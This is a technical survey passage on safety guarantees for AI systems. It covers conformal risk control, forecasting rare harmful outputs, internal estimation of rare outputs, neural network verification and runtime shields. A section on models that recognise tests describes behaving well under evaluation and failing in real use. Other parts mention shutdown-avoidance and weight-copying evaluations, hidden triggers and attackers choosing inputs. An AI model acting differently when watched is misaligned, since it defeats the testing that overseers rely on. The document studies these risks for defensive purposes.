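Leaving the correct label out of a set is only one kind of error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss between 0 and a maximum B that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Engineers calculate the losses on n held-out cases and choose the least cautious setting λ for which

> (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

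The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α. The extra B accounts for the new case by assigning it the largest possible loss.

For example, a filter might block a chatbot's answer when its danger score is too high, with a loss of 1 whenever a harmful answer gets through. With 199 held-out requests and α = 5%, the left side is at most 5% if no more than nine harmful answers get through, so the developers can use the most lenient setting that stays within that limit.

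Researchers have adapted these methods to language models, which produce text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. Quach and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, sample answers to a question until the collection is likely enough to contain an acceptable one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, divide an answer into separate claims, score the model's confidence in each, and delete those below a calibrated threshold. They could guarantee that everything left was correct for 80% to 90% of answers while keeping most of the original text. That is useful for a research assistant, but preventing catastrophic harm requires much lower failure rates. The guarantee also depends on the held-out claims having been correctly labelled as true or false.

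### Are statistical guarantees the best available?

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that developers of learned components should aim for guarantees of this statistical kind. Safety engineers can sometimes claim that a small conventional program is possibly perfect. For a neural network this isn't credible, because failures are too easy to find. Cars and medical devices also work in surroundings that nobody can fully describe, and the proof methods that Bensalem and colleagues reviewed could handle at most about 10,000 neurons, while practical networks have millions. They conclude that an absolute guarantee is infeasible in practice and propose one of the form

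> P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are small. The zero-failure bound has this form, with δ = 5% and ε = 3/n.

Their proposal applies the guarantee to a network and a monitor together. The monitor stores the network's internal features for inputs it has already handled, groups similar ones, and draws a box around each group. Some boxes contain good decisions and others bad ones. The monitor accepts the network's answer when a new input falls into a good box and rejects it when the input falls into a bad one. Engineers would bound the error rate in each box from the number of known points inside it, and separately bound how often new inputs fall outside all the boxes. A monitor that rejects everything would make any network safe, so the difficulty is keeping rejections rare.

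The design is reasonable, but the paper contains no experiment, and Bensalem and colleagues leave the step that combines the two bounds to future work. The method could require a lot of test data. Each box needs about 300 points with no errors to support an error rate below 1%. With a thousand boxes, each at 95% confidence, some 50 of the bounds could be wrong. The points used to draw a box also can't be reused to test it, because the box was drawn to fit them.

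Where ordinary software can block an agent's action outright, doing so is better than bounding how often the agent attempts it. Also, ε is a rate over an assumed distribution of inputs, and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs from that distribution.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts seen so far

A sample with no failures may still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these to predict what would happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the share of its answers that would be harmful if someone sent it repeatedly, instead of recording only whether it produced a harmful answer.

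"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to grow predictably with the size of the sample. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, then −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. As an illustration, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries halved the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. The method fits the curve to only the ten highest probabilities in the sample, because the extreme queries are the ones that matter.

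To test it, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using four Anthropic models, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Larger samples gave more accurate forecasts, and with 900 queries, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

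| Quantity forecast | Average error, in powers of ten |
|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful instructions | 1.7 |
| Share of queries that often produce a key word | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 |

The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. A model's answers to these questions may not predict what it does when it can act freely.

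Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues did not give margins of error for individual forecasts, so the method provides forecasts rather than bounds, and a developer who receives a low forecast can't tell whether it is an underestimate.

Most of the tests also used a stand-in, the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. The team ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which any answer containing a key word counted. They sampled each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and, in 75% of cases, correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The study extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries,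 but nobody has checked, and ten points from a small sample may not be enough to show how the far tail behaves.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center asked whether one could estimate the probability of an output without ever seeing it. They took three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of random text. For each combination, they chose 256 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model would produce between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found nothing.

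One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for having searched. If p(x) is the true probability of input x and q(x) the probability under the biased search, then

> P(output is t) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the model outputs t, otherwise 0].

If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it is in normal use, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. Any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if one can calculate this ratio for the inputs it generates.

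The other family, activation extrapolation, can estimate how often a model outputs the token without finding an input that produces it. For each of n inputs, the main version records the model's internal state just before the output and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial states, and counts how many would produce the token. For example, 65,536 recordings give about 4.3 billion pairs. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee.

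Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Importance sampling did best, activation extrapolation came second, and a simple bell-curve method was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates from all the methods using other tokens whose true probabilities they already knew, and a developer wouldn't have that help.

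They remain interested in the second family because finding an input that causes a failure can be infeasible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model with a hidden trigger might be similar.

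The tests were much simpler than that use would be. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the behaviour was a single output token, which a developer could easily filter out. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for the same range of probabilities, still with a single token as the target. It proposes new scoring rules and a method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one input in ten reaches the first level of a score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then one input in a billion reaches the ninth.

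### When use doesn't resemble the test

All these methods assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, or from another specified distribution. A modest change in the distribution can invalidate the result. Suppose a model fails on one in a million ordinary requests but on one in a hundred requests from an unusual group. If that group makes up 0.01% of the test inputs, the overall failure rate is about two in a million. If it grows to 10% of real requests, the rate rises to about one in a thousand, roughly 500 times as high.

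Developers can allow for limited change in the inputs between testing and use. If no kind of input becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate rises at most c-fold, and the upper limit on that rate after n trials without a failure is 3c/n. But someone has to justify the value of c, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that there was no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the relevant difference between environments.

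With an adversary, c has no useful upper limit. A prompt that would turn up once in a billion random requests can make up every request from an attacker who knows it. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adjust their queries to the model's answers. One could count whole red-team campaigns as trials, but 20 independent failed campaigns support only the claim that fewer than about 14% of such campaigns would succeed. Getting that bound below 5% would take 59 failed campaigns, and either bound would cover only attackers like those who took part.

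### Models that recognise tests

A model can also break the assumption by itself. Suppose it recognises a share r of test inputs as tests and always behaves well on those, but fails at rate p when it believes the situation is real. The testers observe a failure rate of (1 − r)p, so the limit on p after n clean trials is

> 3 / ((1 − r)n).

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean trials count as only 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no limit, and neither more testing nor held-out data for conformal prediction helps.

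Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. Those models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

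These figures are not estimates of r, because a model may recognise a test only when asked about it, and may behave as usual even when it does recognise one. Developers need to know how much recognition changes behaviour, and they can't learn that from a clean test score.

Wu and Hilton suggest that estimates from a model's internals could eventually help. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center also discussed this idea in a 2024 post, *Estimating tail risk in neural networks*. One would define a distribution of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability that an input drawn from it leads to a catastrophic action. The model wouldn't have to misbehave during the test. But catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't trigger it by accident, and no current method can make such an estimate for a large model.

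Monitoring after release is more practical. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Because the sample comes from actual use, most of the difference between test and deployment disappears, though attackers can still change their methods suddenly. For a harm that must never happen, the warning has to come before the first failure, but the forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

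## Proofs about a neural network's behaviour

Statistical bounds no longer hold when an attacker chooses the inputs. A proof that covers every input in a set still holds, whichever of those inputs the attacker picks. Researchers in neural network verification start with a network f, a set X of inputs and a property that the output should have. They want a program that either proves that f(x) has the property for every x in X or finds a counterexample, an x in X for which it doesn't. The ACAS Xu properties and local robustness both fit this form. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network, however opaque, follows a precise sequence of instructions, so proofs about it are possible in principle.

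### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

> y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

We want to prove that y is never negative.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU doesn't change that range. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach −1, x₁ would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it doesn't track that both terms depend on the same inputs.

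The proof has two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU passes its input through, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero, and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, so the property holds for every input.

One could instead divide the square of possible inputs into smaller squares and apply interval arithmetic to each. With squares of side h, this proves that y ≥ −h. Proving that y ≥ −0.01 takes 10,000 squares, and no finite number of squares proves that y ≥ 0. The approach is also infeasible for images, because halving the range of every colour value in an image of 32 by 32 pixels produces 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

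### Lines instead of ranges

Linear relaxation keeps more of the connection between the inputs and each neuron. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Two straight lines then enclose the ReLU:

> αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example, z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. The other ReLU never receives a negative input and needs no approximation. Therefore

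> y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

This is better than −1, but it still doesn't prove the property without a split.

CROWN, a method from 2018, does the same for whole networks. It starts at the output and replaces each ReLU in the last layer with whichever line gives a safe bound. It then substitutes the formulas for the layer before and continues back to the inputs. This produces a linear function of the inputs, which is minimised over a box by setting each input to the bottom of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the top if it is negative. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α to make the bound as tight as possible.

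Bound propagation of this kind is sound but incomplete. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), such methods can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating what a network can do, but they work well in practice.

### Branch and bound

To get a complete method, one can combine bounds with case splits:

1. Compute a lower bound on the output. If it is high enough, the property holds.
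2. Otherwise, search for an input that breaks the property. If the search finds one, it is a counterexample.
3. If neither step succeeds, pick a ReLU whose input could have either sign and create two subproblems, one for each sign.
4. Treat each subproblem in the same way until every one has a proof or one yields a counterexample.

The small network above needed one split. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so the number of cases could reach 2³⁰⁰. In practice, many neurons keep the same sign over the whole input set, and the bounds settle most branches early. The β-CROWN method builds the sign conditions into the bound calculation, so that a graphics processor can work on many branches at once.

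An annual contest between verification tools gives an idea of how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It settled 92 of 186 ACAS Xu problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses the same kind of bounds with splitting and settled all 186.

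### Handing the problem to a solver

Stanford researchers wrote the ACAS Xu properties and checked them with Reluplex, a tool they published in 2017. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations plus one constraint a = ReLU(z) for each neuron, and searches for values that satisfy all of them but violate the property. If no such values exist, the property holds. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, first finds values that satisfy the equations but may violate some ReLU constraints. Reluplex then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a constraint into cases only if it has to repair that constraint repeatedly.

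Another option is mixed-integer programming, for which efficient commercial solvers exist. Each neuron gets an extra variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

> a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0. The solver works faster when l and u are tight, so α,β-CROWN first computes them by bound propagation, and it passes smaller networks to such a solver. NeuralSAT, a competing tool, uses a technique from logic solvers in which it records why a combination of signs is impossible and avoids the same combination elsewhere.

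The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster hardware accounts for some of this progress.

### What NP-completeness implies

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One can show this by turning another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

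> ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

gives 1 for the only combination that breaks this clause (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0) and 0 for the other seven. A network can therefore count the broken clauses. It also has to rule out fractions, which it can do with the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. A program that quickly settled every question about ReLU networks would also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe that no such program exists.

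The result concerns the worst case, so a complete verifier will probably take exponential time on some networks, but these needn't be networks that anyone trains. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 100 competition problems out of 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all in 2026. Incomplete methods avoid the difficulty because they may return "unknown". The main consequence for engineers is that they can't predict how long a proof will take, so they set a time limit and accept that some questions will remain open.

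### What the tools can verify

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of related problems. A tool received 10 points for a correct answer, none for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 94% of the time. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first, settling 2,575 of about 2,700 regular problems (95%) with no wrong answers.

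It won again in 2026, when the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. These are its results on some of the benchmarks used in both years:

| Networks | Weights | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
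| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 problem. Some of those problems allow a change to only one pixel, whereas the transformer problems allow a small change to every colour value in the picture. The kind of network also matters, because transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines.

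The percentages don't measure how well the tools would do on an ordinary picture. For several benchmarks, the proposers removed pictures that the basic CROWN method could already settle, so the remaining ones are harder than average. But teams can also tune their tools to known benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026.

The competition also tests networks in isolation. Sasaki and colleagues describe a sister competition, ARCH-COMP, for networks that steer a moving system.

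### Wrong answers from verification tools

Verification tools can have bugs too. In 2026 the organisers recorded 955 wrong or unsupported answers from Agate, an early prototype. Its developer attributes some of these to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10, while α,β-CROWN, CORA and SobolBox had one or two each. SobolBox had the worst record in 2025. It samples the network's outputs and can report that a property holds when it finds no violation in the samples, an approach its developer describes as unsound.

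The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a claim that the property holds, so they count that claim as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some results are therefore in doubt. On the vision transformers in 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, reported 123. ACT may have proved the other 77 properties, but it gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The proposers of the transformer benchmark had also removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed.

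Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. Manino's 3-SAT problems have known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard for the usual search methods to find. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in 2026 was on SoundnessBench. A better solution would be for each tool to output a proof that a small independent program could check, much as Isabelle checked the seL4 proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

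The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, makes independent checking more pressing. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write the verifier over two months. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. This is strong evidence from testing, but a verifier is supposed to provide better evidence than testing does.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

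Most of these methods reason about exact numbers, but computers round. Take a network with the output

> y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

and an input x between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so it is easy to prove that y ≥ 1. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. The computer rounds the sum back to 100 million, and y is 0 for every input. Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, though somebody who wanted a flawed network to pass verification could put them there.

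Rounding also depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers, and different processors use different orders. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one that required a clear violation and one that also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. On the image classifiers with 100 classes, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two disagreed on at least 19. NNV came first on this benchmark under the strict rule, with no recorded errors, but with the tolerance the organisers counted 19 of its answers as wrong and its score fell to zero. The errors may come from NNV's mode for large networks, which uses conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees, but Kaulen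 and colleagues don't identify the cause.

For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the stated conditions exactly, and recomputed the output on a fixed reference system. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample to mark other tools' proofs as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference system rounds too, so the answer in borderline cases depends on the machine.

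A tool can protect its own calculations from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, which came third in both years, guarantees this kind of soundness when it runs on ordinary processors. The deployed network also rounds, so the safest course is to prove the property with a margin larger than the rounding error the network can incur. Engineers would have to bound that error for the hardware and software they use.

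### Training networks that are easier to verify

Ordinary training takes no account of how hard the network will be to verify. In certified training, the program computes bounds on the network's outputs for all pictures within a distance ε of each training picture, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst result those bounds allow. Interval arithmetic is popular for this because it is fast. Its bounds can be loose, but this matters less here because training can find weights that make them tight. For any given network, there is provably a close one with this property, although according to the textbook the construction is likely to be exponentially large.

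Intervals still exaggerate the danger, and training on them alone tends to reduce accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes two losses:

> (1 − w) × loss on the worst attack found + w × loss allowed by the interval bounds.

Engineers choose the weight w to balance the worst attack found, which underestimates the true worst case, against the interval bounds, which overestimate it. Kaulen trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no change within ε alters the answer.

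| Pictures and largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
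| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Guarantees come with a large loss of accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the best network with guarantees misclassifies about one in six even without an attack. It has a guarantee against changes of up to 2/255 for only two pictures in three. Such changes shift each colour value by at most two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. The guarantee doesn't cover other changes, such as rotating the picture.

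The undecided cases make it hard to compare the networks. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but if every undecided picture were robust, the wide network would score 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Running the undecided cases up to the time limit took the equivalent of about 35 days across the six networks, so verification itself now limits progress.

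### Randomized smoothing

All the methods above work through the network's layers. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it can handle a network of any size. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which classifies an input x by adding random noise to x many times and returning the answer that f gives most often. The noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

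Suppose f returns class A for at least a share pA of the noisy copies, and any other class for at most a share pB. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g returns A for every input within a distance R of x, where

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is about 1.16. R is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values in a small picture by about 0.02, or five steps out of 255, moves the picture a distance of about 1.16.

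The proof is for the worst classifier consistent with the two shares. Moving the input by a distance r shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. A's share falls fastest if the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the shift. Even then, A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and no other class's share is more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Here Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. The two values are equal when r = R, so A stays ahead at any shorter distance. In the example, both are 50% at R.

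The guarantee applies to g, not f, which an attacker may still fool easily. It also holds only with a certain confidence, because developers estimate pA from samples. If f returns A for all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If it does so for all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises to 1.91. Unlike the bounds on failure rates in ordinary use, the guarantee doesn't require real inputs to resemble a test set. The developers add the noise themselves, so it holds for any input the attacker chooses within radius R.

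Certifying a single picture can therefore take 100,000 runs of the network. A larger σ allows a larger radius, but the extra noise hides detail and makes the classifier less accurate, even if engineers train f on noisy pictures.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Another approach uses mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers had a single layer with attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of its input a transformer uses.

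The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 it takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose the network finds the largest number by attending most to it and copying it to the output. One can then check for each pair of numbers that the larger gets enough extra attention, which takes 64² = 4,096 comparisons, and check the copying separately. This proof is shorter, but it must use worst-case bounds for everything the explanation leaves out, so the accuracy it guarantees is usually lower than the exact accuracy.

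*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. An explanation that fits the network well gives a tighter bound for the same computation. Researchers can therefore use the bound to grade explanations, which would be useful even if nobody needed the proof. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding shortens proofs, though they couldn't shorten the part about copying by much.

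The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was error with no apparent structure. Suppose an explanation leaves out 64 small terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs were random, their sum would typically be about 0.8 above or below zero, but a proof has to allow for 6.4. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case, which might extend the method to larger networks but would no longer give a proof.

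### What researchers have proved about language models

Language models are transformers, which use attention, and attention is difficult to bound because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If a verifier has only the bounds −1 and 1 for each of a and b, its lower bound on their product has to be −1, even if a and b are always equal and the product is never negative. Attention then passes the results through softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and bounding each share separately ignores this constraint on their sum. These errors grow from layer to layer. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The proposers had made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one of their standard operations, to make verification feasible.

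Several groups are working on better bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises over softmax exactly, while *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) use other methods for attention and transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) works towards verifying language models through automata, which are much simpler machines that move between states. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), certification of transformers has so far concentrated on robustness to small changes rather than on guarantees about rare events. The paper proposes a method for providing guarantees about rare events, because earlier estimates of rare behaviour had no guaranteed accuracy.

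The proofs about the competition's sentence classifiers come closest to proofs about text. One classifier detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. Each test takes the smallest box containing the lists for variants of a sentence, and the task is to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs cover the small network but not the language model. A new paraphrase can also fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

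Headlines about "proofs" for language models can also refer to proofs that a particular model produced an output. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which takes less than 25 seconds to prove this for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A customer could use such a proof to check that a provider hadn't substituted a cheaper model, but not to check that the output is safe.

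As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof that a commercial language model never produces a given kind of harmful answer. Such a proof would need better bounds, a precise definition of the harmful answers, and coverage of every prompt a user could type. A more realistic use of today's tools, suggested with the sentence benchmark, is to verify a small classifier that screens a larger model's inputs. The guarantee would apply only to the classifier, and only for inputs inside the boxes that the tool had checked.

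## Proofs about the software around a model and the code it writes

Engineers who can't prove much about a large network can still prove properties of the ordinary software that carries out its decisions. If that software blocks every action that would break a rule, the rule holds whatever the network outputs, although the network may still do its job badly. Engineers can also prove properties of programs that a model writes, because a proof about a program doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

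### A water tank with a shield

Control engineers worked this way before language models existed. In the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, a verified rule switches control of a machine between an unverified controller, such as a neural network, and a simpler, verified fallback. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the fallback can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A fast car one metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but its state isn't recoverable because it can't brake in time. The rule has to switch to the fallback before the machine leaves the recoverable states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a rule that checks whether the machine would stay safe if the unverified controller acted for one more time step and the fallback then took over.

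Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses. A version of the paper's water tank example with simple numbers shows how the proof works.

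Suppose the tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and users draw between 0 and 1 litre each second. After opening or closing, the valve can't move again for three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run short of water. If x is the current level in litres, the shield uses these rules:

| Action | Allowed if | Worst case before the next decision |
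|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | x ≤ 94 | Gains 2 litres a second for 3 seconds |
| Keep it open | x ≤ 98 | Gains 2 litres |
| Close the valve | x ≥ 3 | Loses 1 litre a second for 3 seconds |
| Keep it closed | x ≥ 1 | Loses 1 litre |

Each permitted action keeps the level between 0 and 100 litres until the next decision. At least one action is always permitted, because an open valve can stay open up to 98 litres and close above that, while a closed valve can stay closed down to 1 litre and open below that. By induction, the tank never overflows or runs short, however badly the learned controller behaves.

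The proof depends on the flow rates. If 3 litres a second can flow in, opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the level to 103. The shield also has to work correctly, as do the switching rule and fallback controller in Simplex.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks safety while the system runs, so the fallback controller doesn't have to be verified in advance. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

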